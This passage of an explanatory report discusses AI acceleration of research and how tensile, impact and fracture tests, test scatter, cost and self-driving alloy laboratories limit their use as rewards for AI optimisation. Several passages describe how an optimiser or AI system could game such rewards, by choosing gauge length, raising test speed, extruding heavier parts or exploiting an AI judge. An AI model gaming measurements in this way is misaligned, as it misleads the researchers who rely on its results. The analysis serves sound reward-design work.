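In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses similar reasoning to estimate how much faster researchers must be working. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so to double the overall rate through them alone, algorithms would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and research compute matter equally, this requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure to about 10 because new ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.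 Both figures are much less certain than the benchmark scores, since one depends on a simple model and the other on people's impressions of their own work.

Anthropic's statement about its safety threshold is partly a forecast. Under its policy, the company meets the threshold if it either observes or expects AI to double the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A document dated the day before said that Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

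Anthropic said publicly in August that the acceleration had not yet reached a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. The uncertainty is too wide to tell clearly whether the factor was just below or just above 2.

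Progress will keep accelerating only if each step of the loop holds: better models do more useful research, that research has enough compute, and the resulting ideas produce still better models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the first step stronger than before but thinks a shortage of compute could still slow the second. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

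### What the tests leave out

METR's estimate mostly covers tasks with clear answers, and progress may be slower on other tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on one of its four measures, which uses unusual machine-learning problems. On this measure, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

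Even ordinary software can pass its tests and still need much more work. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an agent whose code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. Models have improved greatly since then, but a reviewer may still reject a correct program because other people could not easily understand or maintain it. A loop that selects programs only by their test results does not favor code that is easier to understand or maintain, and it may even make the code worse if a more complicated version scores slightly higher.

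AlphaEvolve lets users add a language model's judgement of qualities such as simplicity to a program's evaluation. This covers more of what people want, but it brings back a judge whose scores the search can learn to exploit. The alternative is to turn each unstated requirement into a fixed check, which can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve could improve a program's score under those rules, but people had to notice when the rules were wrong.

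AlphaEvolve also cannot handle tasks that require experiments by hand. It can check 4,096 coefficients in an instant, but measuring how far a new alloy stretches before it breaks requires a person or a robot to make a sample and pull it.

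## Measuring strength, ductility and toughness

A tensile test measures the strength and ductility of a metal by pulling a bar until it breaks. *Tensile Testing of Metallic Materials* (Loveday, Gray and Aegerter, 2004) describes it as the main test that producers use to control and certify nearly all cast, rolled and forged metal. The test destroys the bar, so no bar can be tested twice. The result depends partly on the bar's shape and on how the laboratory pulls it.

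### Pulling a bar

A technician machines a piece of the metal into a bar with a narrow middle, so that it breaks there and not in the testing machine's grips. The technician measures the cross-section of the narrow part and makes two marks along it, separated by a distance called the gauge length. The machine then grips the ends of the bar and pulls them apart. A sensor records the force, and an extensometer, a device that clips onto the bar, records how far the gauge length has stretched.

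A bar twice as thick needs twice the force, so the laboratory divides both readings by the bar's original dimensions:

stress = force / original cross-sectional area

strain = extension / original gauge length

Suppose the area is 100 mm² and the gauge length is 50 mm. A force of 35 kilonewtons (kN) then gives a stress of 35,000 / 100 = 350 newtons per square millimetre, or 350 megapascals (MPa).

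At low stress, the graph of stress against strain is a straight line, and the bar returns to its original length if the machine removes the load. For steel, the slope of this line is about 200,000 MPa, so a stress of 350 MPa stretches the bar elastically by 0.175%, or 0.09 mm over the gauge length.

The line bends at the yield strength, where part of the stretch becomes permanent. Many metals yield too gradually to show a clear bend, so laboratories usually report the 0.2% proof strength, the stress at which the permanent stretch reaches 0.2%. If the example bar reaches that point at 35 kN, its yield strength is 350 MPa.

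Stretching hardens most metals, so the force continues to rise. If it peaks at 50 kN, the tensile strength is 50,000 / 100 = 500 MPa. Soon afterwards the bar starts to thin at one place, called the neck, and breaks there. The technician fits the two halves together and measures the distance between the marks again. If it is now 60 mm, the elongation is

(60 − 50) / 50 = 20%.

Laboratories often report a second measure of ductility, the reduction of area, which is the percentage decrease in cross-sectional area at the break. If the area shrinks from 100 mm² to 55 mm², the reduction of area is 45%.

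### How the gauge length changes the ductility

The bar's 10 mm of stretch is not spread evenly. Suppose the whole bar stretched by 12% before the neck formed, which is 6 mm over the gauge length, and the neck added the other 4 mm. If the technician had put the marks only 25 mm apart, on either side of the same neck, the even part would have come to 3 mm and the neck would still have added 4 mm:

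| Gauge length | Even stretch | Stretch in the neck | Elongation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm | 6 mm | 4 mm | 20% |
| 25 mm | 3 mm | 4 mm | 28% |

Both rows describe the same metal and the same break, so a learner that could choose the gauge length could raise its ductility reward from 20 to 28 without improving the alloy.

Standards limit this freedom by tying the gauge length to the thickness of the bar, because bars with the same proportions should deform similarly. But the standards do not all use the same proportion. ASTM's *Standard Test Methods for Tension Testing of Metallic Materials* (2024) sets the gauge length of most round bars at four diameters in its E8 version and five in its E8M version. A round bar with a cross-sectional area of 100 mm² is 11.3 mm across. With the stretch assumed above, its elongation would be 20.9% over four diameters and 19.1% over five.

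Engineers convert between gauge lengths with a formula that Oliver published in 1928:

A₁ / A₂ = [(L₂ / L₁) × √(S₁ / S₂)]^0.4,

where A is the elongation, L the gauge length and S the cross-sectional area. For one bar, halving the gauge length multiplies the elongation by 2^0.4, or about 1.32, so 20% becomes 26.4%. The example bar actually gives 28%, because it stretches more in the neck than the formula assumes. A conversion of this kind can therefore introduce an error of its own.

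The testing machine also affects ductility. An ordinary machine's frame stretches slightly under load, and when the neck weakens, the frame springs back and makes the specimen break sooner. Loveday and colleagues describe a machine with a very stiff frame, built by Markowski, that drew specimens down to a fine point and gave much higher ductility than conventional machines. They conclude that ductility is not purely a property of the material. Tensile strength is less sensitive to such details because the force peaks before the neck develops.

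### Why stronger metals usually stretch less

Metals deform permanently through the movement of dislocations, which are line-shaped defects in their crystals. Most ways of strengthening a metal hinder this movement with obstacles, such as atoms of another element, fine particles, the boundaries between crystal grains, or more dislocations. The metal then bears a higher stress before it yields, but it usually also necks or cracks after less stretching.

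The example bar shows why the neck comes sooner. At the peak force, the bar is 12% longer than at the start. Its volume has hardly changed, so its cross-section has shrunk to 100 / 1.12 = 89.3 mm², and the stress on the actual area is 50,000 / 89.3 = 560 MPa. If one part of the bar now stretches by another 1%, its cross-section shrinks by about 1%. To carry the same force, the metal there must become 1% stronger, a gain of 5.6 MPa. As long as the metal hardens faster than that, a thin spot becomes stronger than its surroundings and the stretching moves elsewhere. Once the metal hardens more slowly, the thin spot keeps stretching and a neck forms.

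A metal at twice the stress would have to gain 11.2 MPa for each 1% of stretch. Hardening normally slows as a metal stretches, so the stronger metal usually reaches its limit earlier. Cold working, which strengthens a metal by deforming it at room temperature, also uses up some of the hardening in advance.

Average results that Loveday and colleagues collected from comparisons between laboratories fit this explanation:

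| Metal | Yield strength | Tensile strength | Tensile ÷ yield | Elongation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 316L stainless steel | 231 MPa | 569 MPa | 2.5 | 60.1% |
| S355 structural steel | 428 MPa | 565 MPa | 1.3 | 28.5% |
| 30NiCrMo16 high-strength steel | 1,040 MPa | 1,168 MPa | 1.1 | 16.7% |
| AA5754 aluminium alloy | 106 MPa | 212 MPa | 2.0 | 27.9% |
| EC-H19 cold-worked aluminium | 158 MPa | 177 MPa | 1.1 | 14.6% |

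The high-strength steel has 4.5 times the yield strength of 316L but stretches less than a third as far. Its stress can rise by only 12% after it yields, while the stress in 316L more than doubles. The two aluminium materials show the same pattern at much lower strengths.

The trade-off is clearest among similar metals, and how much of one property is lost for a given gain in the other varies. AA5754 has only a quarter of S355's yield strength but is no more ductile. Some changes avoid the trade-off at least partly, such as making the grains finer, which can make many steels both stronger and tougher.

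To avoid favouring brittle alloys, a developer could reward strength and require a minimum elongation. The policy could then increase its reward by trading elongation for strength until elongation is close to the minimum, where a small measurement error can change whether an alloy passes.

### Three measurements called toughness

One measure of toughness is the area under the stress–strain curve, which is the energy each unit of volume absorbs before the bar breaks. If the example bar's average stress is halfway between its yield and tensile strengths, the area is about 425 × 0.20 = 85 MPa, or 85 joules per cubic centimetre. The same rough method gives 240 J/cm³ for 316L, 184 for 30NiCrMo16 and 141 for S355. A metal needs both strength and ductility to score well. The area also depends on the gauge length, and marks 25 mm apart would raise the example bar's figure to 119.

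Real parts have corners, scratches and holes, and they sometimes take sudden blows. The Charpy test imitates these conditions with a heavy pendulum that strikes a small notched bar. ASTM lists the essentials as a specimen, supports to hold it, a moving mass with enough energy to break it, and a device that measures the energy absorbed. If a 20 kg hammer falls 1.5 m, breaks the bar and rises 1.0 m on the other side, the bar has absorbed about

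20 × 9.81 × (1.5 − 1.0) = 98 joules.

Temperature can greatly change a Charpy result. Ordinary structural steels become brittle when cold enough, a change engineers call the ductile-to-brittle transition. Cooling raises the yield strength, so the metal at the notch may reach the stress that splits its crystals before it can yield. A steel that absorbs more than 100 joules in a warm room may absorb less than 20 in severe cold. Most aluminium alloys and stainless steels such as 316L have no such sharp transition. Two alloys can therefore rank differently in summer and winter tests, and a Charpy result is hard to interpret without the test temperature. Laboratories also check their machines near the transition, and NIST's *Charpy Impact Verification* describes reference specimens for this purpose that absorb 15 to 18 joules in the Izod test, a similar impact test that holds the bar at one end.

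The third measurement, fracture toughness, tells an engineer how large a crack a part can bear. The stress intensity at the tip of a crack is

K = Yσ√(πa),

where σ is the stress in the part, a is the depth of the crack, and Y depends on the shape of the part and the crack. For a shallow crack at an edge, Y is about 1.12. A crack 5 mm deep in a part under 200 MPa gives

K = 1.12 × 200 × √(π × 0.005) = 28 MPa√m.

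The crack starts to run when K reaches the fracture toughness of the material. If the toughness is 50 MPa√m, the part can tolerate an edge crack almost 16 mm deep at 200 MPa but only about 5 mm deep at 350 MPa. An engineer who chooses a stronger alloy to load it more heavily must therefore be able to detect smaller cracks, even if the new alloy is just as tough.

To measure fracture toughness, a laboratory first grows a sharp crack in a notched specimen by loading it repeatedly, then pulls the specimen until the crack extends. In a thin specimen, the metal at the crack tip can contract sideways and deform more freely, so the measured value is usually higher. To get a value that no longer depends on thickness, the classic method requires a thickness of at least

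2.5 × (fracture toughness / yield strength)².

The classic fracture toughness test requires a specimen at least about 6 mm thick for a metal with a fracture toughness of 50 MPa√m and a yield strength of 1,000 MPa. If the yield strength is only 350 MPa, the minimum thickness is 51 mm. At that same yield strength, a metal with a toughness of 150 MPa√m would need a specimen 46 cm thick, so laboratories test such metals with other methods that allow for more deformation. A project that makes only a small button of each new alloy may not have enough metal for the classic test.

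The three measures can disagree because they load the metal differently. In a tensile test the whole gauge length absorbs energy, but in a Charpy test only a small region near the notch does. By the rough estimate above, 30NiCrMo16 absorbs more energy per unit of volume than S355, but that does not show which steel would better withstand a crack. The Charpy result also includes the energy needed to start a crack, whereas a fracture-toughness specimen already has one. An alloy that resists the start of a crack better than its growth will therefore look tougher in a Charpy test than in a fracture-toughness test. A developer who wants to reward toughness has to specify the test, the temperature and the specimen size in advance.

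### Errors in the test and differences in the metal

Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test in the same way, and reproducibility is how closely results from different laboratories agree. Averaged over six common metals, the standard deviation of tensile strength is about 0.9% within a laboratory and 1.3% between laboratories. For yield strength the figures are 1.4% and 2.3%, and for elongation they are 2.8% and 5.4%.

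Results for some metals vary much more between laboratories. Loveday and colleagues give the range that should contain about 95% of laboratories' results. For the steels and aluminium alloys in their collection, this range was ±1.3% to ±5.0% of the average for tensile strength, ±1.9% to ±9.9% for yield strength, and ±8.4% to ±27.6% for elongation, depending on the alloy. The widest range was for the elongation of 316L, which averaged 60.1%, but a single laboratory could plausibly report anything from 44% to 77%.

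Instrument error explains part of this. The European standard of the time allowed errors of up to 1% in each of the force, the extension, the gauge length and the area. If all values within ±1% are equally likely, each of the four errors has a standard deviation of 1%/√3, or about 0.58%. The proof strength depends on all four measurements, so the combined standard deviation is √(4 × 0.58²), or about 1.15%, which gives a 95% range of about ±2.3%.

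The speed of the test adds to the uncertainty, because many metals are stronger when pulled faster. In older studies of steel, yield strength rose by about 10 MPa for each tenfold increase in speed. Over the range of speeds the standard allowed, proof strength changed by 0.1% in one pipe steel but by 6.8% in a 316 stainless steel. Adding this effect to the instrument errors widened the estimated range for the stainless steel to ±4.6%.

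When laboratories compared results for the closely related 316L, the range was ±6.9%, even though participants in such comparisons normally try to use the same speed. Calculated ranges tend to be too narrow, according to ISO's *Measurement uncertainties in mechanical tests on metallic materials* (2024), because a calculation based on the sensors leaves out poor alignment, slow changes in the environment and occasional mistakes in procedure. A comparison between laboratories includes these, along with differences in machines, software, operators and the metal.

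If a machine pulls a strip 5 mm thick only 0.1 mm off centre, the strip bends slightly, and the stress at which its stress-strain curve first departs from a straight line appears 12% too low. *The Determination of Uncertainties in Tensile Testing* (Gabauer, 2000), a guide to testing cold-rolled steel sheet, rates alignment, machine stiffness and software as major sources of error for yield strength but minor ones for tensile strength. Tensile strength is therefore the more robust reward, although designers often care more about yield strength, the stress at which a part starts to bend permanently.

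An AI system that controlled the testing machine's speed could also exploit it to raise the measured strength, and it could gain more on some alloys than on others. In one soft sheet steel with an average proof strength of 134 MPa, switching from the slowest procedure the standard permitted to the fastest raised the result by 23.2 MPa, or about 17%. Loveday and colleagues warned that companies could exploit such weaknesses for commercial advantage. When they wrote, a working group had proposed keeping the speed within 20% of a few set values, which would remove most of this freedom.

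Specimens of the same alloy can differ in strength, so not all scatter is measurement error. Nimonic 75 is a nickel alloy that laboratories use as a reference material, and its makers cut 200 bars from a single one-tonne melt. In one set of 12 tests, the proof strength averaged 314.0 MPa, with a standard deviation of 4.0 MPa and a range of 304.3 to 319.3 MPa. If someone had mistaken these specimens for 12 different alloys, the best would have appeared 15 MPa stronger than the worst.

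In a larger comparison, the 95% range for yield strength was about ±1% when laboratories tested pieces of one Nimonic bar, and about ±4% across the whole stock of bars. Variances from independent sources add, so differences between bars, rather than the testing, account for about (4² − 1²)/4², or 94%, of the total variance. The true share is probably lower, because the organisers chose bars from the two extremes of the stock. But every bar came from the same melt, and using different melts would add variation.

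Given these figures, averaging tests of four specimens from one bar would narrow the ±4% range only to ±3.9%, because all four share whatever is unusual about that bar. Averaging tests of one specimen from each of four bars would narrow it to ±2%.

Charpy tests have similar problems. NIST measures the average energy of batches of specimens on three reference machines, then sells the specimens to other laboratories, which break them to check their own machines. According to NIST, the American standard has required this check since 1964, and the limits for a machine were set at 1.4 joules and 5%. The check compares averages, so a machine with widely scattered results could still pass. Lucon's *On the Possibility of Adding a Repeatability Requirement for the Indirect Verification* considers limiting the scatter too, using a database that held 77,105 records by May 2024.

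In *Evaluation of Bias for Two Charpy Impact Machines*, McCowan, Lucon and Santoyo (2011) measured the absorbed energy in two independent ways and traced most of the scatter to the specimens. The consistent difference between the two machines had another cause, since it shrank considerably when both used the same striker, the part of the hammer that hits the bar. More specimens would have reduced the scatter but not that difference.

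### Time and cost

Measurlabs' *Tensile testing of metals at room temperature by ISO 6892-1* lists the test at €145 per specimen, including machining, plus €97 per order. Results typically take two weeks after the samples arrive. The price per specimen is about a million times the 0.014 cents estimated earlier for running a set of program tests. Testing 16 specimens, the number of attempts that DeepSeek compared for each question, would cost €2,417. Testing one specimen for each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would cost more than €770 million, excluding the cost of the alloys.

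The pull is quick. In one procedure that Loveday and colleagues describe, the machine stretches the bar by 0.025% per second until it has measured the proof strength, then by 0.8% per second. The example bar would reach its proof strength in about 15 seconds and break about 25 seconds later. If the machine kept to the slower speed, the test would take about 13 minutes. Other steps therefore take up nearly all of the two weeks, and automated testing could shorten some of them.

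The more repeated tests of an alloy vary, the more specimens a laboratory must test to distinguish it from a similar alloy. Suppose two alloys differ in yield strength by 1%, and repeated tests of each vary as much as the 12 Nimonic specimens did. A laboratory would need to test 13 specimens of each alloy, at a total cost of €3,867, to reduce the 95% margin of error on the difference to 1%. Reinforcement learning can work with noisier rewards than that if it gets enough attempts, but few laboratories could afford even thousands of attempts.

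### Why one bar does not characterise a material

An aircraft designer needs to know the stress that almost every piece of a metal will bear, rather than the average stress. The US rule for large aircraft, eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values*, requires manufacturers to base strength values on enough tests to support a statistical conclusion. If the failure of a single part would destroy the structural integrity of a component, the value must assure the material's strength with 99% probability and 95% confidence. If other parts could safely take over the load, 90% probability is enough. Designers must also account for temperature and moisture where these matter.

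Many designers take their values from a handbook called MMPDS. According to Battelle's *Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS)* (2024), it covers more than 400 material specifications in 2,700 pages. Its statisticians calculate a bound called T99, a stress that at least 99% of the material should equal or exceed, with 95% confidence. The handbook's strictest value, the A-basis, is either T99 or the minimum in the material's specification, whichever is lower. The B-basis uses 90% in place of 99%.

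For these values, Rubadue (2015), in *Statistical Analysis for Static Design Allowable Properties*, gives a minimum of 100 tensile tests, covering 10 heats (separate melts) and 10 lots (batches that a producer processes together). If the results do not fit one of the accepted statistical distributions, the minimum is 299. That number follows from a short calculation. Suppose 1% of all bars are weaker than some stress. The chance that 299 randomly chosen bars all miss this weakest 1% is

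0.99^299 = 4.95%.

There is therefore a 95% chance that the weakest of the 299 bars lies in the bottom 1%, so its strength can serve as the bound. With 298 bars, the chance that none lies in the bottom 1% is just over 5%. At Measurlabs' prices, 100 tests would cost €14,597 and 299 would cost €43,452, not counting the cost of metal from ten separate melts.

A small sample lowers the bound even when the distribution is known. If the 12 Nimonic results came from a normal distribution, the bound would be the average minus 3.75 standard deviations, or 299 MPa, which is lower than any of the 12 results. With 100 results and the same average and spread, the multiplier would fall to 2.68 and the bound would rise to 303 MPa. More testing can thus raise a design value without any change in the metal, which is legitimate here because the designer knows more. But Rubadue notes that the strengths of real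 materials are not normally distributed. Testing 100 bars from one melt would also miss the differences between producers, which Rubadue says are often significant.

For newer materials, the handbook also publishes provisional S-basis values, which can be based on 30 tests from three heats. Battelle's *Minutes of the 47th MMPDS Coordination Meeting* (2026) records a decision to upgrade two stainless steels, AISI 321 and 15-5PH, from S-basis to A- and B-basis values. The handbook could not include a third, AISI 304, because its specification does not require producers to test each lot before release. Without those tests, nobody could confirm that new lots still matched the lots used to calculate the statistics.

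The choice of which results to count matters as much as their number. Dropping the lowest results raises a calculated minimum, just as deleting a failing unit test raises a pass rate. MMPDS (2026) reports that, in a case about elongation limits, the handbook's committee opposed using engineering judgement to exclude low results. Rules against excluding low results help only if laboratories report their results honestly.

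The part of the product that the bar is cut from also matters. ASTM's *Standard Test Methods for Tension Testing of Metallic Materials* (2025) cautions that specimens from selected parts of a product may not fully represent the whole. For example, the approved values for one 3D-printed titanium alloy come only from the bulk of the printed metal. According to MMPDS, the gauge sections included neither the plate the metal was printed on nor the zone altered by heat. A finished part that includes either could behave differently.

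Toughness values have less statistical support than strength values. In 2025 the handbook's committee was still listing the issues it had to resolve before defining design values for fracture toughness, and in March 2026 an interlaboratory study of one fracture-toughness measure was still under way.

A laboratory searching for new alloys can test one bar of each candidate, discard the weak ones and spend most of its budget on the rest, because it does not need design values for every candidate. But the highest single result is likely to be partly luck. If the laboratory tested one bar of each of 100 equally strong alloys, and the results had the same scatter as those for the 12 Nimonic specimens, the best alloy would on average appear about 10 MPa stronger than it was. To correct this, the laboratory would have to remake the winning alloy in several separate melts, test those, and ignore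 the original result.

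## Robot laboratories that make and test alloys

In a self-driving laboratory, software proposes a design, such as the composition of an alloy, and robots make a sample and test it. The software then uses the result to update its predictions and propose the next design. Automation can remove much of the waiting that makes an order for a 40-second tensile test take two weeks, but every reward still uses up a physical sample.

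One of the busiest of these laboratories runs about 50 tests a day. At that rate, it would take 292 years to collect as many rewards as R1-Zero received in training. Most self-driving laboratories therefore use Bayesian optimisation, which can learn from tens or hundreds of results, instead of training a large model with reinforcement learning.

### Choosing the next experiment

Bayesian optimisation uses a small statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, which predicts the result for any untested design and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The model assumes that similar designs give similar results.

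Suppose the yield strengths of a family of alloys have a standard deviation of 50 MPa around their average, and a single test has an error of 25 MPa. The first alloy tested reads 100 MPa above the average. Part of that is probably luck, so the model multiplies it by

50² / (50² + 25²) = 0.8

and estimates that the alloy is 80 MPa above average, give or take 22. For an untested alloy whose strength should have a correlation of 0.6 with the first one's, the estimate is 48 MPa above average, give or take 42. For an unrelated alloy it is still the average, give or take 50.

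A second rule then decides what to test. A common one is expected improvement, the average amount by which a design would beat the best so far, counting a worse result as zero. If the best value so far is b, and the model predicts m with uncertainty s, then

expected improvement = (m − b)Φ(z) + sφ(z), where z = (m − b)/s.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. Suppose the best alloy so far is 80 MPa above average. One candidate is predicted to be 85 ± 10 MPa above average, so it has a 69% chance of being better, and its expected improvement is 7.0 MPa. Another is predicted to be 60 ± 40 MPa above average. It has only a 31% chance of being better, but it could be much better. Its expected improvement is 7.9 MPa, so the software would test this one.

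GRPO's update makes a successful answer slightly more likely and then discards it, whereas a Gaussian process uses every past result in each prediction, so a single test can change the plan. But what a Gaussian process learns applies only to the family of designs it models, and the method gets harder to use as the number of adjustable quantities grows. *Materials Informatics* (2026) describes an early trial of reinforcement learning on nickel-titanium alloys that was intended to overcome this limit.

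### Crushing printed structures

The first mechanical laboratory of this kind was the Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher, or BEAR, at Boston University. *A Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher for mechanical design* (Gongora, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes five 3D printers arranged around a robot arm. The arm takes each plastic part off its printer, weighs it and puts it in a testing machine, which crushes it and records the force. The reward was toughness, measured as the energy the part absorbed.

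The parts were "crossed barrels", two round platforms held apart by twisted hollow columns. Four numbers define a barrel: the number of columns, their radius, their wall thickness and the angle of the twist. The researchers first had the machine test 600 designs on a regular grid, three times each. They then ran six campaigns of 100 tests each, with the software choosing the tests, and made ten copies of each campaign's predicted best design. Five of these six designs were tougher than the best design predicted from the 1,800 grid tests.

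In a further campaign, several printers worked in parallel. The software's choice after 12 hours and 32 tests matched the best design in the grid, and its choice after 24 hours and 64 tests was better. Gongora and colleagues describe this as an almost 60-fold reduction in the number of experiments. Each design in the grid was tested three times, however, so the reduction in the number of designs tested is about 19-fold.

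The laboratory also measured the noise in its tests by printing and crushing one design 240 times. The standard deviation of toughness was 12.8% of the average, far more than the 0.9% typical of tensile strength when one laboratory repeats a test on a common metal. Heavier copies tended to be tougher, and weight was associated with about half of the variation in toughness (the correlation was 0.71). If the software had controlled how much plastic the printers extruded, it could have raised its reward just by making heavier parts, although the scale would have shown the extra weight.

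Absorbed energy is a poor reward without a limit on force. A car's crumple zone should absorb a lot of energy, but a very strong one would transmit the force of a crash to the passengers. Gongora and colleagues therefore classed a barrel as too strong if it had not yielded when the force reached about 5 kilonewtons.

The next large campaign built this limit into the reward. Snapp, Verdier and colleagues (2024), in *Superlative mechanical energy absorbing efficiency discovered through self-driving lab-human partnership*, chose a threshold stress that the structure must not exceed and defined

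efficiency = energy absorbed below the threshold / (threshold × full compression).

The energy is per unit of volume, and full compression is a strain of 1. If the threshold is 2 MPa and a structure holds an average of 1.5 MPa until it has lost 80% of its height, its efficiency is 1.5 × 0.8 / 2 = 60%. Making the same structure from a stronger plastic does not automatically raise its efficiency, because the threshold rises too.

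The designs were cylindrical shells with eleven adjustable dimensions, printed in seven plastics. The laboratory ran 25,387 experiments, and 13,250 of them gave valid data. A simple cylinder in one rubbery plastic had an efficiency of 39.8%. The best previous material was balsa wood, at 71.8%, and the highest efficiency measured in the campaign was 75.2%.

The team changed the system many times. At first the reward was the efficiency at one fixed threshold, but a design could score badly there for several reasons. After 4,829 experiments, the team began to record each structure's highest efficiency and the threshold at which it occurred, and the best score soon rose from 45% to 55%. Later they noticed that many plastic parts were failing the height check. The printers heated their beds to help the robot remove the parts, and the soft parts were bending as it pulled them off. After the team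 began cooling the parts before removal, the best score rose from 60% to 68%. The last large gain came after the team found that the statistical model was underestimating the best designs, and based it only on results near the current record.

None of these changes came from the optimiser. It would have kept searching with a less informative score and bent specimens, because it had no other information about the parts.

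Boston University has since opened the laboratory to outside researchers. Stanton reports in *Reimagining the Future of Materials Discovery* that new algorithms from a Cornell University group helped raise the energy a structure could absorb from a previous best of 26 joules per gram to 55. Energy absorbed per gram is a different measure from efficiency, and it does not show how much stress the structure would pass to a helmet wearer's head.

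### How much the software saves

BEAR's 60-fold figure is far higher than usual. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 comparisons from 42 studies and found a median acceleration factor of 6, meaning that a reference method typically needed six times as many experiments as the software to reach the same result.

The software was usually compared with random choice. A random search needs 69 tests to have an even chance of finding a design in the best 1%, since 0.99^69 is about 0.5. With a sixfold reduction, the software would need about 12. A metallurgist wouldn't choose alloys at random, so the reduction compared with an expert's search could be much smaller. Most of the comparisons also used old measurements to simulate the searches instead of two new sets of experiments.

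The software's lead over random search was usually greatest after 10 to 20 experiments for each adjustable quantity. Four numbers define a crossed barrel, so that would be 40 to 80 tests. The lead is smaller with far fewer tests because the software has little data to learn from, and it shrinks again with far more because even a random search starts to find good designs.

### From plastic to metal

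A printed plastic part can go straight from the printer to the press, but an alloy needs several more steps before it can be tested. Mulukutla, Khatamsaz and colleagues (2026), in *A BRAVE Alloy Design Campaign (Bayesian Risk-aware Alloy discovery and Exploration)*, melted each 35-gram ingot ten times, turning it over each time to mix the metals. They then heated it for 24 hours, rolled it to 40% of its thickness, heated it again, quenched it in water and cut out about four tiny tensile specimens. They made 48 alloys, all chosen by software, in three rounds that each cost several thousand dollars.

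These steps also change the result. One composition can have dozens of internal structures depending on how it is made, so a laboratory that varies only the composition explores a small part of the range of possible alloys.

*MATAI* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proposes new alloys for people to make and test. Neural networks trained on 837 cast alloys predicted density, strength and elongation from composition, and an optimiser then searched for titanium alloys with four to six main elements. The most promising ones were made and tested, and the results were added to the training data.

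Yield strength rose from 712 to 1,096 MPa over the seven rounds. The alloy that Deng and colleagues single out for its balance of properties has a yield strength of 934 MPa, an elongation of 5.6% and a density of 4.41 g/cm³. It narrowly meets their requirement of at least 5% elongation. Elongation results for common steels and aluminium alloys vary between laboratories by at least 8% of their value and sometimes by more than 25%. If results for titanium vary similarly, another laboratory could measure this alloy's elongation as below 5%.

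Ten alloys in the first three rounds could not be made. Deng and colleagues recorded zero for every property of these alloys, which steers the search away from similar compositions but also trains the networks on false data, since an alloy that cracks during casting does not have zero density. Mulukutla and colleagues instead used one model to predict an alloy's properties and another to predict the probability that it would form the single crystal structure they needed. Their software multiplied the expected gain by that probability. An alloy with an expected gain of 10 and an 80% chance of forming the structure scores 8, so it ranks above an alloy with an expected gain of 7 that is certain to form it.

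Accepting some risk of failure led to stronger alloys, because vanadium increased both strength and the chance of forming a brittle second phase. The three strongest alloys and three of the failures all contained 24% vanadium, the most the researchers allowed.

The largest throughput figure for metals comes from Radical AI, a company in New York. Latent Space's *The Self-Driving Lab*, an interview with Radical AI's chief executive, Joseph Krause, gives the company's figure of 1,200 alloys made and characterised in six months, or between six and seven a day. That rate, equivalent to 2,400 a year, is about five times the target of a US defence programme that aimed for 500 alloys in a year, although the accompanying article calls it nearly ten times as fast.

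Radical AI's laboratory can make and characterise more than 25 alloys in a day, according to Rock-Torcivia (2026) in *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab*. Robots make all the samples and run the microscopes and X-ray instruments by themselves, but tensile testing, which pulls a sample until it breaks, is only semi-autonomous. Some alloys may therefore be characterised without a tensile test, so the number of strength and ductility rewards could be well below the number of alloys. Hoefler, Ikeda and colleagues, in *Automated system for high-throughput process-structure-property dataset generation of structural materials*, collected 2,400 data points in 13 days, including yield strengths, by pressing a tiny tip into the metal instead of pulling bars.

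### Turning several properties into one reward

An optimiser needs a way to rank two alloys even when one is stronger and the other more ductile. In some of its searches, MATAI multiplied two properties together, so an alloy that was very poor in either one scored badly. One search maximised tensile strength times elongation (a measure of ductility), and from the fourth round it also used yield strength times elongation to rank candidates.

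But the product of yield strength and elongation can still be higher for the wrong metal. MATAI's balanced alloy scores 934 × 5.6, or about 5,200. The 316L stainless steel in the earlier table scores 231 × 60.1, or about 13,900, although it yields at a quarter of the stress. MATAI also needed its limit on density, which excludes steel. And when elongation is low, a small change in it has a large effect on the product. Raising elongation from 5% to 6%, which is half a millimetre on a 50 mm gauge length, increases the product by 20%, as much as raising the yield strength from 934 to 1,121 MPa.

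Another common method is a weighted sum. Suppose a laboratory has made three alloys, and divides each strength by 1,200 MPa and each elongation by 45% so that the best value of each counts as 1:

| Alloy | Yield strength | Elongation | Equal weights | 70% weight on strength | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 300 MPa | 45% | 0.625 | 0.475 | 13,500 |
| Balanced | 750 MPa | 20% | 0.535 | 0.571 | 15,000 |
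| Brittle | 1,200 MPa | 1% | 0.511 | 0.707 | 1,200 |

With equal weights, the soft alloy scores highest. Once the weight on strength passes about 57%, the brittle alloy scores highest, though it would be useless in most structures. The balanced alloy does not score highest at any weight, because on a graph of strength against elongation it lies below the straight line between the other two, and a weighted sum always gives at least one end of such a line a higher score than a point below it.

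In *Towards Autonomous Experimentation*, Khatamsaz, Wagner and colleagues (2025) also warn, in general terms, that giving one property more weight pulls the search towards extreme values of that property, and that many extreme solutions lie outside the range designers want.

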